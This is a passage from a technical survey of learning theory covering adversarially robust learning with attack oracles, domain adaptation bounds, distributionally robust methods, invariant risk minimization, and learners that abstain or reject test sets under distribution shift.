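Nobody has a formula for the set of images that look the same to a person. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* therefore assumes that the learner can get information about the perturbation map only from the Perfect Attack Oracle, which finds a perturbation that a classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none. A learner that must withstand several kinds of attack can call a separate oracle for each.

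An ordinary PAC learner is no longer enough. The 2020 paper shows that a robust learner may need k attacks even if the class has VC dimension 1 and the learner can find a hypothesis that fits any set of labelled points. Suppose the hypotheses are singletons, which output 1 at exactly one point, and the right label is 0 on all k perturbations of an input. The training algorithm may return a singleton that outputs 1 at one of these perturbations. An attack finds that point, and the learner adds it to the data with the label 0. The algorithm can then return a singleton that is wrong at another perturbation, and this can happen k times. A vote among three singletons would solve this problem, but the theorem's lower bound holds however the learner uses the algorithm.

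The usual VC guarantees assume that the points come from a fixed distribution. An attacker instead chooses them in response to the current classifier, as in online learning, so the Littlestone dimension L matters here. Each successful attack counts as a mistake, as a counterexample does with local equivalence queries, so at most L attacks can succeed against an optimal online learner. For the class of singletons, at most one can.

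The simplest method, CycleRobust, attacks the current classifier at each training example and updates it after every success, until no attack succeeds in a full pass. This takes about m × L attacks. The final classifier depends only on the examples where an attack succeeded, and there are at most L of these, so a compression argument gives a sample size of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε.

The 2020 paper's learner makes fewer attacks than CycleRobust but needs more examples. It needs at most (2L/ε) × log(L/δ) examples and the same number of attacks. For example, L is 1,000 for functions that take 1,000 bits and output 1 if at least one bit in a particular subset is 1. With ε = δ = 0.01, this learner then needs at most about 2.3 million examples and as many attacks, while CycleRobust needs about 280,000 examples but may make 280 million attacks.

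L can be far larger than d, so Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also looked for a learner whose sample size does not depend on L. They ran CycleRobust on small subsets of the sample and combined the results by boosting. This takes on the order of d × d*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, but the number of attacks was L times a factor of about

2^(d² × d*²),

which for d = 3 and d* = 15 is 2^2025, even without the logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting required a list of all the perturbations on which the hypotheses could behave differently, and to compile it the learner first ran CycleRobust on every subset of a certain size. Bagging does not need the list. With it, Montasser reduced the number of attacks to L times a polynomial in d and d*.

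The factor L cannot be removed in general. An example is the class of thresholds on n points in a row, which output 1 up to some point and 0 after it. The data are only the two end points, the left labelled 1 and the right labelled 0. The adversary can move the left end point to any point up to an unknown dividing line, and the right end point to any point beyond it. Only the threshold at that line is robust, and every other threshold has a risk of at least ½. The learner has to search for the line, because it learns little more from an attack on a threshold than which side of the threshold the line is on. It provably needs at least ½ log₂(n − 1) attacks, or 10 for a million points, even if it knows the data distribution exactly. Here L is log₂ n, about 20 for a million points, and a binary search takes about that many attacks.

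For an arbitrary class, the known lower bound is only of order log log L. This bound still grows without limit as L grows, so no fixed number of attacks is enough when L is infinite. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Montasser's thesis, states that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle if and only if it is online learnable, meaning that L is finite. Linear classifiers with real-valued weights are therefore not robustly learnable with such an oracle, although order n/ε examples are enough to learn them when the map is known. If the numbers have limited precision, an earlier algorithm can learn these classifiers, and the attacks it needs depend on how many bits describe each number.

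These bounds are for the realizable setting. When the best robust risk in the class is R* > 0, a weighted vote can guarantee a risk of 2R* + ε with L/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of m² attacks, where m is the sample size. To guarantee R* + ε, the 2021 method tries all 2^m subsets of the sample.

Real attack programs can miss perturbations that would succeed. The limit of L successful attacks still applies to them, even if the attacker changes strategy over time, provided that some hypothesis in the class withstands every attack and the learner sees the correct label after each attack. A developer who cannot update the classifier after release gets a weaker guarantee. On the order of L log(L/δ)/ε examples and attacks are enough to make the classifier robust to the attack program used in training, but a better program may still defeat it.

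### When the learner knows only a family of maps

A developer may know what kind of changes an attacker can make but not how large they can be. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the true map from each input to its possible perturbations belongs to a known family. The easiest families are ordered, meaning that of any two maps, one is at least as demanding as the other for every hypothesis in the class. Balls of unknown radius form one such family.

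In the realizable setting, a learner can handle an ordered family without any attacks if d is finite. It finds the most demanding map under which some hypothesis is robustly correct on the sample, and trains against that map. The true map cannot be more demanding, because some hypothesis is robustly correct under it too. For linear classifiers and balls of unknown radius, this means choosing the boundary with the largest margin.

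The published sample size is of order d × 2^d × log(1/δ)/ε. Bagging should remove the factor 2^d, although neither 2026 paper covers this case. The new proofs only require each hypothesis to be robustly correct on its own training subset, and a hypothesis that is robustly correct there under a more demanding map is also robustly correct there under the true one.

Without realizability, samples alone are not enough. Suppose 60% of inputs are the number 0 with label 1, and 40% are the number 10 with label 0. The class consists of thresholds that output 1 up to some cut-off, and the adversary's budget is either 3 or 8. With a budget of 3, a cut-off of 5 has zero risk. With a budget of 8, the perturbation sets overlap, and the best choice is to output 1 everywhere, which has a risk of 40%. Any classifier with zero risk for budget 3 has a risk of 100% for budget 8, and any other classifier has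 a risk of at least 40% for budget 3. The training data are the same in both cases, so this is another two-point argument.

The learner could settle this with one attack by submitting the classifier with cut-off 5 and the input 0, because the oracle finds an error only if the budget is 8. Lechner and colleagues proved that on the order of m² attacks are enough in the agnostic setting for every ordered family and every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner finds the most demanding map that each subset of the sample allows, sorts the subsets by these maps, and uses attacks in a binary search to find the largest subset that some hypothesis fits under the true map. The bound does not depend on L, so it applies to linear classifiers too.

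If the family is a union of several ordered ones, attacks can be necessary even in the realizable setting. In the same example, suppose the adversary can move only one of the two inputs, by up to 8, but the learner does not know which. The classifier must output 1 from 0 to 8 to be safe when 0 moves, but must output 0 from 2 to 10 to be safe when 10 moves, so no classifier is safe in both cases. With k ordered families, the learner can train one classifier for each and use attacks to choose among them. A set of k classifiers has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ k, so the number of attacks grows only with the square of log k. This method covers balls of unknown radius under any of several measures of distance.

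Attacks do not help with every family. Suppose the adversary can move both inputs towards each other by separate, unknown distances, so that their perturbation sets meet at an unknown point. The learner must again find the dividing line, which now has infinitely many possible positions. Lechner and colleagues show that no finite number of attacks is enough, even though thresholds have VC dimension 1.

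## Learning when test inputs come from a different distribution

The adversaries so far could change each input only within its perturbation set. The whole test distribution can also differ from the training distribution, for example when a company trains a spam filter on one person's email and installs it for someone else. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation. The learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution S and often also unlabelled inputs from the test distribution T. (Papers on the subject call T the target distribution, which is unrelated to the target function.) Nobody perturbs the test inputs, so we measure a hypothesis h by err_T(h), its ordinary error on T.

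Most of the theory assumes covariate shift, meaning that S and T share one labelling rule, but it also needs an assumption that connects the two distributions.

### Density ratio and discrepancy

One such assumption limits how rare an input can be in training compared with testing. Let C be the smallest value of S(A)/T(A) over all sets A that T can produce. The region where h is wrong then has at most 1/C times as much probability under T as under S, so under covariate shift

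err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) / C.

With C = ½, a source error of 1% guarantees a test error of at most 2%. But C is zero if T produces inputs that S never does. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of two hospitals whose different X-ray machines have no chance of producing nearly identical images.

The discrepancy is less demanding, because it compares S and T only on regions where two hypotheses in the class disagree. It is the largest value of

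|S(h ≠ h′) − T(h ≠ h′)|

over all pairs h, h′ in the class. If the class has finite VC dimension, a learner can estimate it from unlabelled samples. Let λ be the smallest sum err_S(h) + err_T(h) that a single hypothesis in the class achieves. Then every h in the class satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + discrepancy + λ.

To see why, let h* be the hypothesis that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most err_T(h*) plus the probability under T that h and h* disagree. The probability that they disagree under S differs from the probability under T by at most the discrepancy, and is itself at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

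This guarantee covers learners that ignore the unlabelled test inputs. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, remarks that such results show when adaptation is not needed. A learner that uses the test inputs might work under weaker assumptions.

### Which pairs of assumptions fail

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy and a small λ. The bound above shows that the last two together are enough for domain adaptation. The paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either of them, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

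Under covariate shift, the test error can be large even when the discrepancy is small. In one example, 2,000 points lie in a row, S is uniform on the odd-numbered points, and T is uniform on the even-numbered ones. The class consists of thresholds, which output 1 up to some cut-off. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly as many odd points as even ones, so the discrepancy is only 0.1%. The target labels every odd point 0 and labels the even points either all 0 or all 1. The learner's data are the same in both cases, so by the two-point argument, the test error averaged over the two cases is at least ½ for any number of labelled and unlabelled examples.

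Covariate shift holds here because no point occurs under both distributions, S and T, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if S and T gave every point a tiny probability. They also point out that when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, the same input will rarely appear in both samples. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift.

In one example of covariate shift with a small λ, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All test inputs lie above 0.9. The threshold with the lowest source error cuts off at 0.7, so it outputs 0 on every test input. A popular alternative is to reweight the source examples to resemble the test inputs. This gives zero weight to every example below 0.9, so the learner outputs 1 on the test inputs.

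Now suppose above 0.9 the source inputs fall on the odd points of a fine grid and the test inputs on the even points. The test labels may then be all 1s or all 0s. If they are 1s, reweighting gives a test error of 0% and ignoring the test inputs gives 100%, and if they are 0s, the results are reversed. In both cases some threshold has source and test errors that add up to at most 20%, so λ is fairly small, and it shrinks further if we narrow the intervals. The discrepancy is about 90%.

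### A bounded density ratio and unlabelled test inputs

In these examples, the source distribution almost never produces the inputs that matter at test time. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, excluded such cases and still found that the number of samples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

Suppose S is uniform on N possible inputs and T is uniform on an unknown half of them. The target function gives one label to that half and the opposite label to the other half. Every input is at least half as likely under S as under T, so C = ½. The learner also knows that one of the two constant functions has zero test error, and a single labelled example from T would identify it.

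Without one, the learner needs an input that appears in both its samples, because such an input comes from the right half and has a label. Each labelled source input matches a given test input with probability 1/N, so m labelled and u unlabelled inputs produce mu/N matches on average. If N is a million, 1,000 inputs of each kind produce one match on average. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

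Urner (2013) states the bound in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*. If ε + δ is at most ¼, no learner succeeds on all such problems unless

m + u ≥ √(N ln 2) − 1.

That is about 832 examples for a million possible inputs. For strings of 100 bits it is about 940 trillion.

The proof reduces the Left/Right problem to domain adaptation. In the Left/Right problem, an algorithm receives a sample from each of two distributions and a third sample from one of them, and must decide which distribution produced the third sample. If we had a good domain adaptation learner, we could label the inputs in the left sample 0 and those in the right sample 1, and mix them with coin flips to make a labelled source sample. We would then hide one input from the third sample and give the learner the rest as unlabelled test inputs. The label it predicts for the hidden input would identify the distribution,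 with error probability at most ε + δ. But if the two distributions are uniform on disjoint halves of the N inputs and no input appears twice in the samples, no algorithm can do better than guess.

This result is consistent with the guarantee err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h)/C, which helps only if the learner can make its source error small. Here the learner has a good class for T but not for S. Each constant function is wrong on half of the source inputs, so λ is ½, although the discrepancy for this class is zero.

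Unlabelled inputs can take the place of most of the labels. Ben-David and Urner analysed a learner that discards each labelled source example whose input does not also appear in the unlabelled test sample. It then chooses a hypothesis that fits the remaining examples. If some hypothesis in the class has zero test error, it needs roughly

(d + log(1/δ)) / (C²ε)

labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, however large N is. The price is an unlabelled sample of at most 2N ln(3N/δ)/ε, which is about 340 million for N = 1,000,000 and ε = δ = 0.1. With a fixed number of labels, the matching argument shows that the unlabelled sample must indeed grow in proportion to N.

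Assuming that nearby inputs share a label does not remove the problem in high dimensions. Suppose the inputs lie in a unit cube with 20 coordinates, and points with different labels are at least 1/9 apart. The cube contains a grid of 10^20 points at that spacing, and the target can label them in any way. By the bound, a learner then needs about 8 billion examples.

Proper learners can need test inputs even when source data are unlimited. In a simple version of an example from Urner, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 1, 0 and 1, and are equally likely under the source distribution S. The test distribution T is uniform on either {−1, 0} or {0, 1}. No linear classifier is right on all three points, so each one has a test error of at least ½ in one of the two cases. To choose a classifier that is right on both test points, the learner has to know whether T includes −1 or 1, and one unlabelled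 test input other than 0 would reveal this. An improper learner could memorize the three labels instead.

These are all worst-case results. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead puts a probability distribution over the possible combinations of S, T and target. It measures how uncertain the test labels remain after the learner has seen both samples, and proves that this uncertainty gives a lower bound on any learner's risk. A problem can therefore be easy by this measure even if the learner would fail on a rare combination.

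### How many test examples a source example is worth

Often a learner can get some labels from the test distribution, but at a higher price. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, determined how the achievable error depends on both sample sizes. They mostly assume that the same hypothesis is best under S and T. The excess error of h is its error minus the lowest error in the class. The transfer exponent is the smallest r such that, for some constant K and every h in the class,

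(excess test error of h)^r ≤ K × (excess source error of h).

If r = 1, the test error falls in proportion to the source error. If r = 2, a source error of 0.01% guarantees only that the test error is at most about 1%, ignoring K. The case r = 2 arises, for example, when the target is a threshold, the test inputs are uniform, and the source inputs become steadily rarer close to the threshold. Moving the threshold by a small distance t then changes the labels of a fraction t of the test inputs, but only about t² of the source inputs.

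With m_S labelled source examples and m_T labelled test examples, and almost no noise in the labels, the best excess test error that a learner can guarantee is about the smaller of

(d/m_S)^(1/r) and d/m_T,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the labels can be arbitrarily noisy, both exponents are halved. The lower bound also covers improper learners. Its proof places all the data on d points and changes only the label probabilities, so slightly that the samples hardly reveal which version is real. For every learner, some version then produces an error of at least this order with probability at least 2%.

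Take d = 10 and a million source examples:

| Transfer exponent r | Equivalent number of test examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | about 3,200 |
| 3 | about 460 |

For r = 2, a learner needs either three million more source examples or about 6,300 test examples to halve its error. To reach an error of 1%, it needs about 1,000 test examples or 100,000 source examples, so test labels are the better purchase unless each costs more than 100 times as much as a source example.

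The formula also shows that combining the samples helps little, because a learner that knew r could ignore the less informative sample and lose only a constant factor. In practice r is unknown, and choosing between two trained classifiers on a small held-out test sample can be too inaccurate. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this by minimizing the source error only among hypotheses that are close to the best on the test sample. This achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, without an estimate of r. They also give a procedure that buys both kinds of example in growing batches, uses unlabelled test inputs to decide when to stop, and has a total cost close to the lowest possible.

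Transfer can be easier than discrepancy or density ratios suggest. Let S be uniform on [0, 2], T uniform on [0, 1], and the target a threshold at ½. The test error of any threshold is at most twice its source error, so r = 1. But the discrepancy is ¼ even if we compare each threshold only with the target, so judging by discrepancy, the test error might stay at 25%. For a second example, consider linear classifiers through the origin, with S and T uniform on two spheres of different sizes centered there. No input occurs under both distributions, so C = 0, but every such classifier has the same error on both spheres.

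The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer. In the example with r = 2, swapping the source and test distributions gives r = 1. The exponent can be below 1 if the source produces many inputs near the target's boundary. With r = ½, 1,000 source examples are about as useful as a million test examples for learning a threshold, ignoring constants.

### Error that more source data cannot remove

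If the best hypothesis for the source is not the best for the test distribution, r is infinite. If that hypothesis has an excess test error of 5%, the source term in the guarantee becomes 5% plus an amount that shrinks with m_S. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the added 5% as necessary. With d = 10, a few hundred labelled test examples can help more than any number of source examples.

A similar penalty appears in generative modelling. A diffusion model learns to produce data such as images by reversing a process that gradually adds noise, which requires the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density. In *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) studied how well a learner can estimate the score from n examples if the test distribution may differ from the training distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to w. This distance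 is based on the root-mean-square distance that probability mass moves, not the greatest distance.

They measure the squared error of the estimated score, averaged over diffusion times from t₀ to T. (T is now a time, and a smaller t₀ means that less noise has been added.) For data in a bounded region of n-independent dimension k, their estimator has an error of at most a constant times

1/(n × (T − t₀) × t₀^(k/2)) + w²/(t₀ × (T − t₀)).

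Only the left-hand term shrinks with n. The other is unavoidable because, when the training data are uniform on a cube and t₀ and w are small enough, every estimator has an error of at least 0.00025 × w²/(t₀(T − t₀)) for some allowed test distribution.

This is again a two-point argument, with two test distributions that lie within distance w of the training distribution but have different scores. The training sample comes from the cube in both cases, so it contains no information about which score is right. With w = 0.05, t₀ = 0.005 and T = 1, the lower bound is about 0.00012, while the shift term in the upper bound is about 1. The bounds depend on w and t₀ in the same way, but their constants differ by a factor of about 8,000.

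When the data have low-dimensional structure, the shift term starts to dominate with fewer training examples. With the same numbers and k = 10, the two terms are equal at about 640 billion examples, ignoring constants. If the data lie on an unknown two-dimensional plane within that space, k becomes 2 and the terms are equal at about 400 examples, beyond which more training data would bring little improvement. The shift term does not depend on the dimension.

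### What distributionally robust methods can offer

A learner can prepare for a shift without knowing exactly what it will be. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the hypothesis with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within some distance of the training sample. Robust satisficing instead sets an acceptable loss and chooses the hypothesis whose excess over that loss grows most slowly with the size of the shift.

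Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, proved upper bounds on the excess test loss of both distributionally robust optimization and robust satisficing. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between S and T, this time based on the average distance moved, and suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. For ordinary training, the bound contains the term L × D, and an example shows that this linear dependence on D cannot be improved. Distributionally robust optimization replaces D with the distance from T to the nearest distribution it was trained to handle, but adds a penalty that grows with b. With L = 1, D = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the shift term falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the penalty. Robust satisficing keeps D but multiplies it by a number smaller than L, and also adds a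 penalty.

If the data have bounded diameter, the sampling part of the error shrinks like 1/√n, without the exponential dependence on dimension in some earlier bounds. The penalties do not shrink with n, and neither does another term for the difference between the best achievable losses under S and T. These upper bounds are therefore compatible with the diffusion result, though they concern a different loss.

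The methods also need information that the training sample does not contain. Li and colleagues recommend distributionally robust optimization when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the learner greatly underestimates the size. In their inventory example, demand will rise by an uncertain amount, and both methods increase advance orders to avoid expensive emergency orders.

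### How many training environments are needed

Data from several sources may show which patterns are stable. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for input features that make the same classifier optimal in every training environment. They hoped this classifier would also work in new environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested this idea in a model where the learner has infinitely many examples from each environment. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for others, called environmental features, such as the background of an animal photograph. If the observed input is a linear function of all these features, then apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only the stable features if and only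 if there are more environments than environmental features, so 100 environmental features require at least 101 environments.

An example with two environmental features shows why. Suppose that for inputs labelled +1, the features average 3 and 1 in one training environment and 1 and 3 in another. The signs are reversed for inputs labelled −1, and the noise is equal throughout. The sum of the features averages 4 in both environments, so it looks stable, and IRM uses it because it lowers the training error. In a new environment with averages of −3 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. In a third training environment with averages of 2 and −1, the sum would have averaged 1, which would have exposed the problem. In general, each training environment adds one equation that a misleading combination must satisfy, and a solution exists until the equations outnumber the features.

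The theorem covers only IRM and similar objectives. But in this example, the training data would look the same if the sum were stable, so no method could tell from that data whether it is.

When the input is a nonlinear function of the features, even many training environments may not be enough for IRM. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the stable features near the training environments and all the features elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features, it can differ from the ideal classifier on fewer than one in 10^54 training inputs, so it nearly satisfies IRM's criterion. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained classifier, and if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies at least about 97.5% of inputs. The construction proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that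 training would find it. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible conditions would rule out this classifier, but ordinary training could then be expected to work too.

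## Abstaining or rejecting test data when the shift is arbitrary

The guarantees in the previous section all needed some link between the training and test distributions. A learner can do without that link if it is allowed to abstain. A program trained on lung scans from before 2019 cannot recognize COVID-19, but it could pass unfamiliar scans to a doctor.

### Abstaining on individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proposed PQ learning, named after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives m labelled examples from P and m unlabelled inputs from Q. It outputs a hypothesis h and a set A of inputs that it is willing to answer, and it must keep two probabilities small:

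- the error on Q, which is the probability that an input from Q lies in A and h mislabels it
- the abstention rate on P, which is the probability that an input from P lies outside A.

Q can be any distribution. The model still assumes covariate shift and a target from a known class of finite VC dimension d.

The limit on abstentions applies to P, although the learner will face inputs from Q, because Q may consist entirely of inputs that P never produces, and the learner may then have to abstain on all of them. Where the distributions overlap, a low abstention rate on P also limits abstentions on Q. For example, if P is uniform over photographs of 100 mushroom species, and Q is uniform over nine of these species and one new one, a learner that never abstains on P answers at least 90% of the inputs from Q.

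The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for places where the training data leave the label open:

1. Choose a hypothesis h from the class that fits the training examples.
2. Among all hypotheses that fit them, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still in A. (At the start, A contains every input.)
3. If this rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test sample, remove from A every input on which the two disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

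For example, suppose the target outputs 1 on an unknown interval of the line and 0 elsewhere. The training inputs labelled 1 run from 3 to 7, and the nearest inputs labelled 0 are 2 and 9. If many test inputs lie between 7 and 9, some other interval that fits the training data disagrees with h on many of them, so the learner abstains there. If only a few test inputs lie there, the learner can label them all, because even wrong labels would add few errors.

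When the algorithm stops, h has error at most ε on the test sample. The target fits the training examples, so if h were wrong on more than an ε fraction of the test sample, the target would count as a rival and the algorithm would continue.

The learner rarely abstains on inputs from P. Every rival agrees with h on the training examples, so the learner never abstains on those. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the region where the learner abstains is defined by few hypotheses. Because this region is simple and contains no training examples, a fresh input from P falls in it with probability at most of order d/(εm), up to a logarithmic factor.

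A smaller ε therefore means fewer errors but more abstentions. The two balance when ε is about √(d/m). Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on P is at most ε* and the error on Q at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2m)/m) + 8 ln(16/δ)/m.

With d = 10, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 3.4%.

### Why the rate is √(d/m)

Ordinary learning has a much smaller error, of order d/m. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. Their proof uses the class of all functions on the positive integers that output 1 at exactly d of them. P is uniform over the first 8m integers, and Q is uniform over the first √(8dm). The target function outputs 1 at d integers chosen at random from those Q can produce.

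With the same numbers as before, P covers eight million integers and Q the first 8,944. Each integer appears in the training sample with probability at most 1/8. With probability at least ½, the sample therefore misses at least half of the 8,944 integers and at least five of the ten ones. The learner cannot tell the unseen integers apart, so it does best to treat them all alike:

- If it abstains on them, its abstention rate on P is at least 4,472 / 8,000,000, or 0.056%.
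- If it labels them 0, it gets at least five of the 8,944 integers wrong, so its error on Q is also at least 0.056%.
- If it labels them 1, it is wrong on nearly half of Q.

The expected sum of error and abstention is therefore at least 0.028%, and in general at least ½√(d/(32m)). This holds even if the learner knows Q exactly, so more unlabelled inputs do not help. To bring the sum down to ε, the learner needs at least order d/ε² labelled examples, compared with d/ε in ordinary learning. The upper and lower bounds have the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, but their constants are far apart. In this example the upper bound is about 10%.

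Neither bound depends on the number of possible inputs, unlike Ben-David and Urner's bound for domain adaptation. But a class that contains every possible target in their problem has a VC dimension equal to half the number of inputs, so the PQ guarantee is useless for that problem too.

Wrong training labels weaken the achievable guarantee. Suppose each of ten inputs has probability 1% under P, all training labels are 0, and Q is uniform over the ten. The target outputs 1 on one of them, but the training data don't show which. Abstaining on all ten rejects 10% of P, and labelling them all 0 gives an error of 10% on Q, although only 1% of the training labels are wrong. In general, if the best hypothesis may have an error of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the rejection rate on P plus the error on Q is below √(η/8).

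The guarantee also holds when an adversary picks the test inputs after seeing h. This version needs on the order of d/ε² test inputs as well as training examples, and the learner must see the test inputs before deciding which to answer. Otherwise the adversary can find one mistake and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters by filling half of a test set with copies of eight misclassified images, each with one pixel slightly changed. An existing method that chose what to answer without looking at the test set failed on the copies. A simple classifier trained to distinguish training images from test images could keep both errors and abstentions low.

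They also advise against PQ learning when the training data underrepresent some groups of people, since the learner may then abstain mostly on those groups.

### Paying for each abstention

PQ learning does not penalize abstentions under Q. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), Kalai and Kanade assign a loss of 1 to each error on a test input and a fixed loss α to each abstention. Their learner's loss is about that of ordinary learning plus α times the total variation distance between P and Q, the smallest share of inputs one must change to turn one distribution into the other. If α is 0.2 and an adversary replaces 5% of the test inputs, the extra loss is at most about 0.01. The PQ guarantee also implies a bound on this loss, but it is weaker because it has a √(d/m) term instead of the smaller d/m.

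In return, the guarantee weakens as the distributions move apart. If they do not overlap, the extra loss can be as high as α, which a learner could also achieve by abstaining on everything.

Rejectron also has to find hypotheses that fit its data as well as possible, which can take too long even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade studied faster methods in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) and proved that PQ learning is computationally equivalent to reliable agnostic learning. In reliable agnostic learning, the learner must almost never make one kind of error, such as a false alarm, and must otherwise do nearly as well as the best hypothesis that never makes it. Both tasks can be done in polynomial time for parities. For conjunctions, a fast algorithm for either task would also give a fast PAC learner for DNF formulas (ORs of conjunctions), and finding one is a long-standing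 open problem.

### Rejecting the whole test set

A learner may find it easier to judge the test set as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced TDS learning, in which the learner either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a hypothesis. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

- If it accepts, its hypothesis has error at most ε on the test distribution.
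- If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The learner has no guarantee of being useful after a shift. It may reject the test set because of a harmless change, or because of a few strange inputs in an otherwise ordinary set.

For classes of small VC dimension, the main obstacle is computation rather than the number of examples. A learner can accept whenever the estimated discrepancy is small, but all known ways of computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Most research therefore concerns running time, usually with Gaussian training inputs in n dimensions.

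A polynomial-time learner is enough for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The learner estimates the boundary from the training data and checks that few test inputs lie where the remaining uncertainty about the boundary could change their label.

This check fails for boundaries far from the origin. In 100 dimensions, suppose the boundary is at distance 10 in an unknown direction. A Gaussian input lies beyond it with probability about one in 10^23, so every training label is 0 and the learner can't infer the direction. About half of all Gaussian inputs have length at least 10, and each of these would lie beyond the boundary for some choice of direction. The uncertain region is therefore so large that the learner would reject even without a shift.

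Klivans and colleagues separately handle the case where all training labels are the same. The learner averages products of up to about log(1/ε) coordinates over the test sample and compares these averages with their values under a Gaussian. If they match, few test inputs lie far out in any one direction, so the learner can safely predict that same label for every input. The whole algorithm takes time n^(O(log(1/ε))).

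*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) showed that this is close to the best possible for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages. The exponent has to grow roughly like log(1/ε), at least when ε is no more than order 1/n⁴. The proof uses a test distribution that is Gaussian except in one hidden direction, where it has the same low-order averages as a Gaussian but produces more inputs far from the origin. Whether the target outputs 1 on those inputs or 0 everywhere, the training labels are almost certain to be the same. The learner therefore has to reject this distribution while accepting a true Gaussian, even though their low-order averages match.

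The difficulty disappears for a single linear classifier if each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training data, because the learner can then locate the boundary. Under the same assumption, polynomial time is enough for intersections of a fixed number of linear classifiers through the origin. But for an intersection of two linear classifiers with arbitrary boundaries, the exponent must still grow roughly like log(1/ε).

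Some classes are much harder to learn with a TDS guarantee than without one. A function on n bits is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. On uniform inputs, ordinary PAC learning of monotone functions takes 2^(√n) time, up to factors in the exponent, while TDS learning takes 2^(Ω(n)) time. The same gap holds for convex sets under a Gaussian distribution.

### Turning a rejection into abstentions

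Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that TDS learning and PQ learning are equally hard in the distribution-free setting, up to polynomial factors, even though TDS learning looks easier because the learner can reject all the test data at once.

A PQ learner can be built by first running the TDS learner and, if it accepts, using its hypothesis on every input. If the TDS learner rejects, its decision depends on whether the m unlabelled inputs came from P or Q. As inputs from Q replace inputs from P one at a time, the probability of acceptance falls by a constant in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by order 1/m. Placing a new input in that position gives a test that distinguishes single inputs from P and Q slightly better than chance.

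Repeating this step divides the inputs into regions. The PQ learner abstains in regions that contain almost only test inputs, and it uses the TDS learner's hypothesis in regions where the TDS learner accepts. In regions that contain almost only training inputs, the PQ learner can give any answer, because inputs drawn from Q rarely fall there.

The known hardness of PQ learning therefore applies to TDS learning too, so a fast distribution-free TDS learner for linear classifiers, even with a margin, would solve the DNF problem. But the 2026 paper also shows that if the learner can make membership queries before it sees the test set, it can PQ-learn linear classifiers in polynomial time on any pair of distributions.

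The reduction runs the TDS learner on pieces of the training distribution, so it does not apply to learners that work only for Gaussian inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives direct PQ learners for Gaussian and other well-behaved training distributions. They work if the target lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close on average. The 2023 method required the stronger condition that the average squared gap between the polynomials be small.

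### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of decisions. A learner imitates an expert in an environment whose behaviour may have changed arbitrarily, and it may stop when it is unsure. For a task of H steps, the error allowed at each step is about 1/H of the error allowed for the whole task. Because of the 1/ε² rate, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H², so a task ten times as long needs 100 times as many.

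In 2023 Goel and colleagues introduced a model in which an adversary inserts inputs into a stream. In each of T rounds, the learner sees either a clean input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or one that the adversary chose. It predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Mistakes count in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs. The learner does not observe which inputs were clean. One application is branch prediction, where a processor either guesses which branch a program will take or waits.

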